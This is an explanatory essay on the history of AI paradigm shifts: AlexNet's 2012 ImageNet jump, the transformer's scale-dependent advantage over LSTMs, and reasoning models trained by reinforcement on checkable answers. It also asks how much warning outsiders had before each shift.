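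The winning programs in 2010 and 2011 already learned from data, but only in their last step. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) describes how these programs first converted each photograph into a list of features that researchers had designed by hand, such as the pattern of edges around certain points. A support vector machine, a standard statistical method for sorting items into classes, then learned which features went with which label.

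AlexNet, the 2012 winner, learned the features too. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reprinted in 2017) describes how it passed raw pixel values through eight layers with about 60 million adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning that each slid small filters across the image to detect the same patterns everywhere. A filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can therefore detect one anywhere else, and the network needs far fewer weights than if it had to learn each position separately. The last three layers combined the results into a probability for each of the 1,000 labels.

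Understanding AI points out that the design differed only slightly from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. But the new network had a thousand times as many weights as one LeCun described in 1998, which had 60,000.

A network of AlexNet's size needed a lot of computation and many training examples. Graphics processors supplied the computation. Manufacturers had developed these chips for video games, which, like neural network training, require many simple calculations at the same time. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, software that let people use its graphics processors for other work. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards in five to six days, hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor, according to Understanding AI.

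A network with 60 million weights can easily memorise a small set of photographs without learning anything that works on new ones. Earlier labelled collections usually held tens of thousands of images at most, but the Toronto team had 1.2 million from ImageNet. The team still had to guard against memorisation, so they trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs as well. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that units cannot rely too heavily on one another.

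The team used data from the 2010 contest to measure how much several refinements helped. Splitting a larger network across two cards reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, balancing the activity of neighbouring units reduced it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring positions reduced it by 0.3. Even if these gains add up, they total 2.7 points, far less than the 9.8 points by which AlexNet beat the 2012 runner-up. Most of the lead must have come from using a large network that learns its own features from a large dataset. Dropout and a simpler type of unit that trained several times faster also mattered, because they made a network of this size practical.

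### How large the jump was

These are the winning error rates on the contest's own training data, from Russakovsky and colleagues:

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall from the year before | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | AlexNet |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | Several deep networks averaged together |

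Accounts of AlexNet often give its error as 15.3%, but that version had trained on extra images.

Converting the 2012 result into years of earlier progress requires a way to measure progress. Percentage points are the simplest unit, but cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. One way to allow for this is to use the logarithm of the error, which counts every halving equally. Another is to use one divided by the error, which counts each halving more than the last.

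| Unit of progress | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Years of progress | After subtracting the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| One divided by the error in per cent | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives 3, 4 and 6 years for the same three measures, which agrees with the last column. It defines even a moderate discontinuity as at least ten years.

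The figures depend on a trend with only two points, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous. The 2012 runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the older methods made no progress on this test that year. If the record without deep networks fell by 2.4 points over two years instead of one, the earlier pace was half as fast and AlexNet was twice as many years ahead of it, which gives discontinuities of about 7, 9 and 12.5 years. The largest would count as moderate, but all three are far below a century.

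Progress also stayed fast after 2012. The error fell by another 29% in 2013 and, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, almost halved in 2014. A forecast that assumed a return to the old rate of progress would have been badly wrong within two years. This fits the pattern Grace noticed in the AI Impacts survey, in which jumps often coincide with a lasting change of pace.

The size of the jump also depended on the test. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that some methods do better with little data and others with a lot. Deep networks usually need large datasets, and support vector machines can often beat them on small ones. They therefore argue that ImageNet revealed a better method and also led researchers to judge methods in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where deep networks do best.

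They do not deny that AlexNet was much better at labelling photographs. Worryingly, though, their argument implies that people watching for the next shift could miss it. If a new method does better only above a certain amount of data or compute, it will look inferior on every test below that level, and the test that would reveal its strength may not exist yet, just as there was no dataset like ImageNet until 2009.

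### How fast computer vision switched

In 2012, one team in the contest used a large deep network. The vast majority of entries used one in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. This switch took about two years, compared with a decade for the earlier one in computational linguistics.

Shared benchmarks are probably part of the reason. Church and Liberman report a suggestion that researchers had been slow to appreciate neural networks because they had no way to test whether they worked well. The contest gave everyone the same photographs and scoring method. The Toronto team also released its code for graphics processors, and other groups could afford the same gaming cards.

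Nine of the 18 teams that entered the labelling contest in 2013 beat AlexNet's score from the year before. A University of Oxford team that had come third in 2012, using hand-designed features, reduced its error from 27.0% to 15.2% in 2013. AlexNet's inventors therefore had only a short lead, but they had published their method, and a secretive group might have kept its lead for longer.

Contest entries probably exaggerate how fast the field moved. Only six teams had entered the labelling contest in 2012, so most of the 2013 teams were new to it and had no old method to give up. Contestants also have a strong reason to copy the last winner. In the detection contest, where programs had to find objects within a photograph, the 2013 winner still relied mainly on hand-designed features and used a neural network only to adjust the scores.

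The computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik describes a similar timescale in Communications of the ACM. He attended the October 2012 workshop in Florence where Krizhevsky presented the results. Everyone was impressed, but they debated whether the method would work on other tasks and whether other groups could reproduce it. Many went back to their laboratories to find out, and within a year or two the evidence was quite clear.

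### What was public before 2012, and who noticed

The components of AlexNet had been public for years. Most of the dates below come from Understanding AI and *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), an account by a curator at the Computer History Museum.

| Date | Public event | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularise backpropagation | A wave of enthusiasm that faded in the 1990s |
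| Mid-1990s | Banks use LeCun's convolutional network to process cheques | Interest fades after poor results on larger images |
| 2006 | Hinton and colleagues publish a better way to train deep networks | Interest from a minority of researchers |
| 2007 | Nvidia releases CUDA | Downloads peak in 2009, then fall for three years |
| 2009 | Li's team publishes ImageNet | The conference gives it a poster, not a talk |
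| 2009 | Hinton's group trains a speech recognition network on Nvidia chips | Hinton urges other researchers to buy the chips |
| 2011 | Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland start winning image contests | Little change in mainstream computer vision |

The Swiss result of 2011 was the closest to AlexNet. Cireşan's group also trained a convolutional network on graphics processors, and it won four contests by Hsu's count. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, which argues that the Swiss group deserves more credit, reports that in one contest, for recognising traffic signs, its system did twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest rival program. So a neural network had beaten people at a visual task in a public contest a year before AlexNet. Hsu attributes the muted response to the datasets being smaller than ImageNet, and Malik remembers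 vision researchers dismissing some of the popular small datasets as toys.

Hinton's 2006 work would have been a less precise guide. It used unlabelled data to pre-train a network one layer at a time, to give the network a good starting point. According to Malik, research on learning without labels in those years had little success on the benchmarks the field cared about. AlexNet did not need this pre-training and started from random weights, which many researchers had thought would never work for a deep network. Someone who followed the 2006 work closely would have been watching the right people, but could easily have expected pre-training on unlabelled data to be the technique that succeeded.

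Most of the people who recognized the shift early were already working on neural networks. After the speech results of 2009, Hinton told about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, which the company refused. Sutskever believed that networks would keep improving with more data, saw that ImageNet provided it, and persuaded Krizhevsky to try. LeCun stood up after the Florence talk and called it proof. Google also moved quickly, paying $44 million within months for the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed.

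Some of the people who made AlexNet possible did not expect it. Li had created ImageNet without thinking much about neural networks, which she considered outdated until the 2012 results came in. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, intended CUDA for scientific computing, not AI. Around the time of AlexNet's success, reviewers for the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues. According to the prologue to the AlexNet paper, the reviewers objected that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

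The sceptics had reasonable grounds for doubt. Neural networks had disappointed people twice, and before large datasets and fast chips were available, they lost to other methods on most tasks. Malik, one of the sceptics, told Hinton that the vision community would need to see results on the real-world datasets it used. That was a reasonable test, and most of the doubters changed their minds soon after AlexNet passed it. Other unfashionable methods also had loyal supporters and occasional successes before 2012, and most did not take over the field. To pick out neural networks in advance, someone would have needed a reason to expect that they, in particular, would improve with scale.

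AlexNet came with almost no warning. Three people worked on it for about a year, and Krizhevsky trained it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Nobody watching chip sales or large research budgets would have spotted it. In these respects it resembles the small, cheap and obscure project in the takeoff scenario. But AlexNet could only label photographs, and even with five guesses it missed the right label for about one in six. The race to improve on it was much more visible and soon took far more computing power. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Dotan and Milli shows that the compute behind the best-known AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards, which is more than elevenfold growth a year.

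## From recurrent networks to transformers

Text has an order and can be of any length, so in the mid-2010s most researchers who applied deep learning to language used recurrent networks, which take in one word at a time. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, which takes in a whole passage at once, and nearly all leading language models now use it. Later experiments compared the two designs under similar conditions and found that the transformer's advantage was modest in small training runs and grew with their size. Nobody could have measured the transformer's full value in 2017, whereas AlexNet's lead was clear from a single contest.

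### How an LSTM reads text

The most successful recurrent network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from the 1990s. It keeps a memory, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the text so far. At each word, it updates the memory and then uses it to predict the next word.

The hard part is keeping old information. Earlier recurrent networks recalculated their whole memory at every word. The error signal that guides training faded as it passed back through all these recalculations, so the networks rarely learned connections between distant words. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, in *xLSTM*, identify two central ideas in the LSTM, the constant error carousel and gating. The carousel carries the memory forward by addition, which lets the error signal travel back without fading. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network works out afresh at each word:

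new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new information)

If a forget gate stays at 0.99, about 61% of a stored value remains after 50 words, compared with only 0.5% if the gate stays at 0.9. The network learns during training when to keep or discard a value.

Even so, the LSTM has to fit everything it retains into a memory of fixed size. It is also slow to train, because it can't begin on the 500th word of a text until it has finished the 499th. This leaves much of a graphics processor idle, since the chip is designed to do many calculations at once.

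### Attention and parallel training

Attention gives a network direct access to earlier words. For each word, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers. The query represents the kind of information useful at that point, the key represents the kind of information the word can supply, and the value holds the information itself. The network multiplies a word's query, entry by entry, with the key of each word up to that point and adds the products to get a score for each key. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100% and mixes the values in those proportions.

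Suppose a transformer has to continue "The letters from my brother". The verb must agree with "letters", even though "brother" is nearer. Say the query at "brother" scores 3 against "letters", 1 against "brother" itself and 0 against the other three words. Each word's share is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score, divided by the total for all five words. "Letters" gets about 78%, "brother" 11% and the others 4% each. The mixture then carries mostly information about "letters", which makes a plural verb such as "were" more likely. The published version also divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, to keep scores from growing too large in big networks.

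A transformer computes attention several times in each layer, with separate queries, keys and values for different kinds of connection between words. Attention alone ignores word order, so the network also receives numbers that mark each word's position.

During training, the whole text is available from the start, so the transformer can calculate the queries, keys and values for every position together and predict every next word at once. A mask hides later words from each prediction. For a text of 1,000 words, an LSTM needs 1,000 sequential steps, while a 12-layer transformer needs only 12 rounds of calculation, each with enough parallel work to use a graphics processor fully. However, the transformer must compare every word with all those before it, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 words, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. The speed advantage also applies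 mainly to training, because a transformer writing new text must finish each token before starting the next.

### From attention to GPT-3

Researchers developed the transformer and its successors in public.

| Date | Public step |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio add attention to a recurrent network for translation |
| September 2016 | Google announces a translation system that combines LSTMs with attention |
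| June 2017 | Eight researchers, most of them at Google, publish "Attention Is All You Need", which keeps attention and drops recurrence |
| June 2018 | OpenAI publishes the first GPT, a transformer with 117 million weights |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3, with 175 billion weights |

Recurrent translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. The 2014 version of attention solved this by letting them use the original words while translating.

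The larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a 100-point scale for how closely a translation matches human ones. This was a clear advance in translation, but it did not make it obvious what GPT-3 would do three years later with about 800 times as many weights. Before GPT-3's release, GPT-2 had already made the newspapers because OpenAI at first withheld its largest version for fear of misuse.

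### Measuring the value of a new method

Researchers usually compare two training methods by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If an LSTM needs 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to predict text as well as a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer's gain is 6. A gain is scale-independent if it is the same for training runs of every size, and scale-dependent if it changes with the size of the run.

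An influential estimate came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data on 230 models, 103 of them transformers, to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They attributed a factor of about 7 to the transformer, which is a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale and equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. They noted that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

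On that account, the transformer was one large improvement in a steady stream. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training models. They first ran ablations, which remove or reverse one improvement at a time to see how much more compute the model then needs. The improvements included a better way of marking word positions, a different formula for the network's units and a new schedule for shrinking the adjustments to its weights during training.

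These improvements were surprisingly small. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the changes the team tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only some of its weights for each token) raised the total to about 76-fold. That is 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

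*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, reports that the changes separating a 2017-style transformer from a modern one gave a 1.3-fold gain together, compared with the 3.5-fold gain expected if their separate effects multiplied.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same collection of web text. The models were tiny, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Some prediction error is unavoidable. The rest fell as compute grew, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the modern transformer.

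Although the two exponents are close, they imply that halving the avoidable error takes about 31,000 times more compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times more with a transformer. The 2017-style transformer already had an exponent of −0.089, so nearly all the difference came from the original switch from LSTMs to transformers, and little from the six years of refinements that followed.

### Extending the line

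According to Forethought, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. If the gain grows as a power of compute, its exponent is

log₁₀(28 / 6) ÷ log₁₀(10¹⁷ / 10¹⁵) = 0.67 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.33

and the gain at compute *C* is about 6 × (*C* / 10¹⁵)^0.33. Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.7.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Basis |
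|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.3 | Calculated from the line, near the smallest runs |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 | Within the range of the experiments |
| 10¹⁷ | 28 | Slightly beyond the largest LSTM runs |
| 10¹⁹ | 130 | Extrapolation |
| 10²¹ | 610 | Extrapolation |
| 10²³ | 2,800 | Extrapolation |

A researcher who compared the two designs at 10¹³ FLOP would have seen almost no difference between them. The table's figures for the largest amounts of compute are much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, objects that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate by more than five powers of ten. Nobody has tested whether the gain keeps growing at the same rate over that range.

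Small errors in the exponent also change the extrapolated gain a lot. Epoch AI reads the same experiments as showing gains of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶, which implies an exponent of 0.42. The slopes in a later revision of the paper imply about 0.28, if compute is counted on the LSTM's side. Starting from a gain of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, the lower exponent gives a gain of about 1,000 at 10²³ FLOP, and the higher one gives about 14,000.

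Gundlach and colleagues also revised the total gain they accounted for between 2012 and 2023, from a factor of 6,930 in the abstract for a 2026 conference to 3,360 in a later version. The abstract attributed close to 90% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent changes. In the later version, the switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, or 72% of the logarithmic total. When the team changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and one other change still accounted for most of the gain in every case.

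The other change corrected how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. In 2020, a team at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on bigger models. A developer who followed this advice with ten times the compute would have used about 5.4 times as many weights and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the DeepMind researchers who trained Chinchilla found that weights and text should grow at roughly similar rates. Forethought reports that the two methods are about equally good at 10²⁰ FLOP, but that the newer one gives at least a tenfold gain at the scale of the largest recent models.

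The comparison may also have understated what the LSTM could do. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the field spent years finding the best settings for transformers, and that similar effort might have improved the LSTM's results. They deliberately used the kind of LSTM available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a modernised LSTM predicted text better than standard transformers trained with the same compute, and that the compute it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text. So Gundlach's experiments show that the transformer beat the recurrent networks available at the time, but not that attention was the only way to improve on them.

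### What would have happened without more compute

Forethought uses these results to estimate how much progress there would have been if training runs had stopped growing. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months, which is close to the earlier estimate of eight. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen about 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

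The second rate is probably too fast. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) dates the 155-fold gain to 2012–2023, which would make the doubling time about 18 months. With either set of dates, most of the gain comes from the transformer. Its gain on the line above is about 60-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which leaves a factor of two or three for everything else.

The eight-month halving therefore suggests more invention than there was. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary field that switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its models. If the transformer's gain over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the earlier measurement method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though the algorithms had not changed since the switch.

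The measured rate of progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but shows only a twofold gain that does not grow when compared with an ordinary transformer.

That constant gain of 2 came from published estimates and is probably too low. Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20 at 10²⁰. The figures differ greatly, but in both studies the gain grew with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum summary of the research, suggests that simpler comparisons come out low because mixture-of-experts models need much more text than ordinary ones to perform at their best, and many studies give both designs the same amount. If this is right, the share of progress that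 depends on scale is even larger than the paper estimated.

### A method that looks dull at first

Small tests are an unreliable way to spot the next paradigm early. A method that depends on scale can look unpromising in them, as deep networks did before ImageNet. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some might even do worse than existing methods in small tests, so a laboratory that relied on such tests would discard them. Small tests can also make an idea look too promising. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

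The mistake about how to divide compute shows how long such errors can stay hidden. The flawed advice was public for two years, and many capable people relied on it. Byrnes suggests that it survived because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because exposing it required a series of expensive runs.

Reassuringly, the transformer became dominant gradually. Its advantage grew as developers trained larger models, many of which they published or sold. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about ten years of computation on a single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second. An outsider who missed the 2017 paper could still have noticed the transformer's progress when GPT-2 or GPT-3 came out.

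Forethought adds that as compute grows, good methods that depend on scale become harder to miss. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and many groups would have enough compute to notice the improvement. A single group would struggle to keep the discovery to itself for long.

But it now takes more compute to attract attention. The same chip could perform 10¹⁹ FLOP in about three hours, and a hundred of them could perform 10²¹ in the same time. On the line above, 10²¹ FLOP is enough to reveal a 600-fold advantage, and a large AI company already owns far more than a hundred chips. The transformer's history would offer little warning about a method that first showed its advantage at this scale, and none about one that worked well with very little compute.

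### How much else has improved since 2018

Byrnes concludes that the transformer was important, but that other changes to the core learning algorithm have improved its efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate includes a factor of about 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the refinements in the ablations, and 2 for tricks the experiments didn't cover. It excludes the Chinchilla correction, better training data, software tuned to particular chips, methods for handling longer texts, and new training stages such as reinforcement learning for reasoning.

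As a rough check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat cost $73, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests the fall could break down into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software tuning and 8 for better data. Byrnes chose these factors to show that the estimate is plausible and did not measure them separately.

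Byrnes, who by his own account has no experience of training language models, sees this history as modest support for a fast takeoff, because it suggests that researchers get close to the limits of a new method quickly. Several findings make the tenfold figure look low. If mixture-of-experts gives a 7- to 20-fold gain at large scale, it could account for most or all of the tenfold figure by itself. Gundlach also analysed a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible on fixed data, and estimated an improvement of about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026, or nearly 30-fold in total. However, some of the winning tricks probably work only at that size or on that test, and the organiser doesn't expect all of them to carry over to larger models.

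People inside the industry give much higher figures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that improvements in algorithms and efficiency were worth about a factor of 4 a year. Byrnes suspects this counts some hardware gains twice, but concedes that Amodei knows far more about the subject. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. That figure includes the later training stages, which Byrnes sets aside, so his estimate and MIRI's could both be roughly right.

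Better data may explain much of the remaining gap, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models on different combinations of published designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a gain of 12 on a set of fairly easy questions, while the newer designs gave 3.7. This fits Byrnes's estimate well, but Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on designs mattered little. Much of that work went into preventing the instability and memory shortages that tend to affect very large training runs. A small experiment doesn't show this benefit, because a small model would have trained successfully anyway.

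## Reasoning models in 2024 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Google and OpenAI developed the transformer and the early GPT models openly, but by 2024 the leading companies kept most details of their training methods secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and GPT-6 Astra two years later. Because both came from a closed company, they are the best tests so far of how much outsiders can notice before a new method appears.

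### How checkable answers train a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model first tries 5 and 5, calculates that their product is 25, and goes back to try 3 and 7. This text, called the chain of thought, works as a scratch pad because the model writes it one token at a time and can refer back to it. A longer chain also lets the model do more computation on a harder problem.

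Ordinary language models can do some of this when asked. Developers make them much better at it through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with automatic tests:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program checks each final answer.
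3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
4. The model moves on to other problems, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts that average from each score, so a right attempt counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25, before some rescaling. The method doesn't score individual steps, but habits such as checking a result or dropping a failed approach occur more often in successful attempts, so training over many problems strengthens them.

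If all 16 attempts fail, each one's score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time, and pretraining such a model takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its ordinary model V3, and only about 18% of that amount to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1.

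### What was public before o1

Researchers had published the main ideas well before o1. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that adding a few worked solutions to the prompt raised the score of Google's PaLM on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. Two months later, Zelikman and colleagues described STaR, the "self-taught reasoner". They had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle.

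In May 2023 a team at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. For the paper, people labelled about 800,000 reasoning steps, mostly as right or wrong. A model trained on these labels was better at picking correct solutions than one trained only on whether the final answers were right.

In November 2023, around the time OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, Reuters reported on an unpublished internal project called Q*. It could solve some math problems at about the level of a schoolchild, and some staff thought it might be a breakthrough. According to Neuron Makers, an online account of the field, Q* led to a project codenamed Strawberry, which became o1. Reuters reported on Strawberry in July 2024, and one of its sources compared the method to STaR.

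Outsiders therefore had nearly ten months' notice that OpenAI was excited about reasoning and two months' notice of its rough approach, but they had nothing to test. The first report was easy to dismiss because existing models could already solve school mathematics problems in 2023.

A close reader of the papers could also have picked the wrong technique. Grading each step of a model's reasoning looked like the most advanced idea in 2023, but DeepSeek later trained R1 mainly by checking final answers, and reported that grading steps had not worked well. Hinton's 2006 work was a similarly imprecise guide to AlexNet.

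DeepSeek released R1 and published its method on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of o1. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In Epoch AI's table of METR's results, the time horizon is 22 minutes for o1-preview, 27 for R1, and 39 for the full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024.

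OpenAI had hidden most of o1's chain of thought, which would have been useful to imitators. But DeepSeek had been working on similar ideas for some time, and in February 2024 it published a paper on using reinforcement learning to teach a model mathematics. If Q* was an early form of o1, OpenAI got its first promising results at least 14 months before outsiders had a published recipe of similar quality. A company that kept such a model for internal use might have held its lead longer, since rivals would not have seen results showing that the approach worked.

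### How much faster progress became

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The others are METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to write working machine learning code without outside tools.

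Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure: a straight line, a line with at most one bend, two separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepen over time, the steepest of which reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the later data, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. This is a better test of a curve than its fit to the data used to draw it, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

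The evidence for acceleration was strong on all four measures except WeirdML, and across the other three, the two separate lines fit the data best. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast as the other. However, several of the steepening curves fit almost as well on individual measures, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

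A single straight line best forecast progress on WeirdML. Developers had not focused their training on working under such tight limits, which may be why progress there did not speed up. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

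A later update from Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models. These figures allow a rough estimate of the jump by AI Impacts' method:

| Model | Release date | Score | Lead over the June 2024 record | Years of progress at 6 points a year | After subtracting the time that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | – | – | – |
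| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Even if o1-mini and o1 count as a single advance, the discontinuity is less than two years, far below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. The change was much bigger on narrower tests. OpenAI's announcement reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

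The faster pace of progress mattered more than the initial jump. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, 2.3 times the earlier rate. Grace noticed the same pattern in older technologies.

### Whether the faster trend began before o1

The timing makes it hard to credit reasoning models for the whole change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to its index and found that the best-fitting bend was on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. The 90% range for the date was wide, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, but all of it falls before o1-preview's release. On METR's time horizons, the best-fitting bend was in October 2024, which fits the reasoning-model explanation better.

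The early date may partly come from forcing the two lines to meet. Suppose progress ran at 6 points a year, jumped by 4 points in September 2024, and then ran at 14 points a year. The steeper line gains 8 points a year on the shallower one, so if it is extended backwards, the two cross half a year before the jump, in March 2024. A method that allows a bend but no jump would tend to put the bend near that crossing. A jump of 4 points is realistic, because o1-mini scored 136.6 and the best ordinary model that month, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7.

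But progress in non-reasoning models had also sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score among them rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 6.7 points in the six and a half months to October 2024, when Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these scores have margins of error of several points, so the difference between the two periods may be smaller than it looks.

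One likely explanation is that developers had already begun using more reinforcement learning on ordinary models. Epoch AI notes that increased reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and greater use of compute when answering all arrived within a few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. If reinforcement learning was responsible, some of the benefits of the new training method reached the public before OpenAI announced o1. Outsiders could have measured the improvement but would have had to guess its cause.

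### Stacked S-curves and the slowdown expected in 2026

METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, used METR's updated figures to calculate a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024. The post predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning had started as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times without adding much to the total, but they would no longer be able to do so once it made up a large share.

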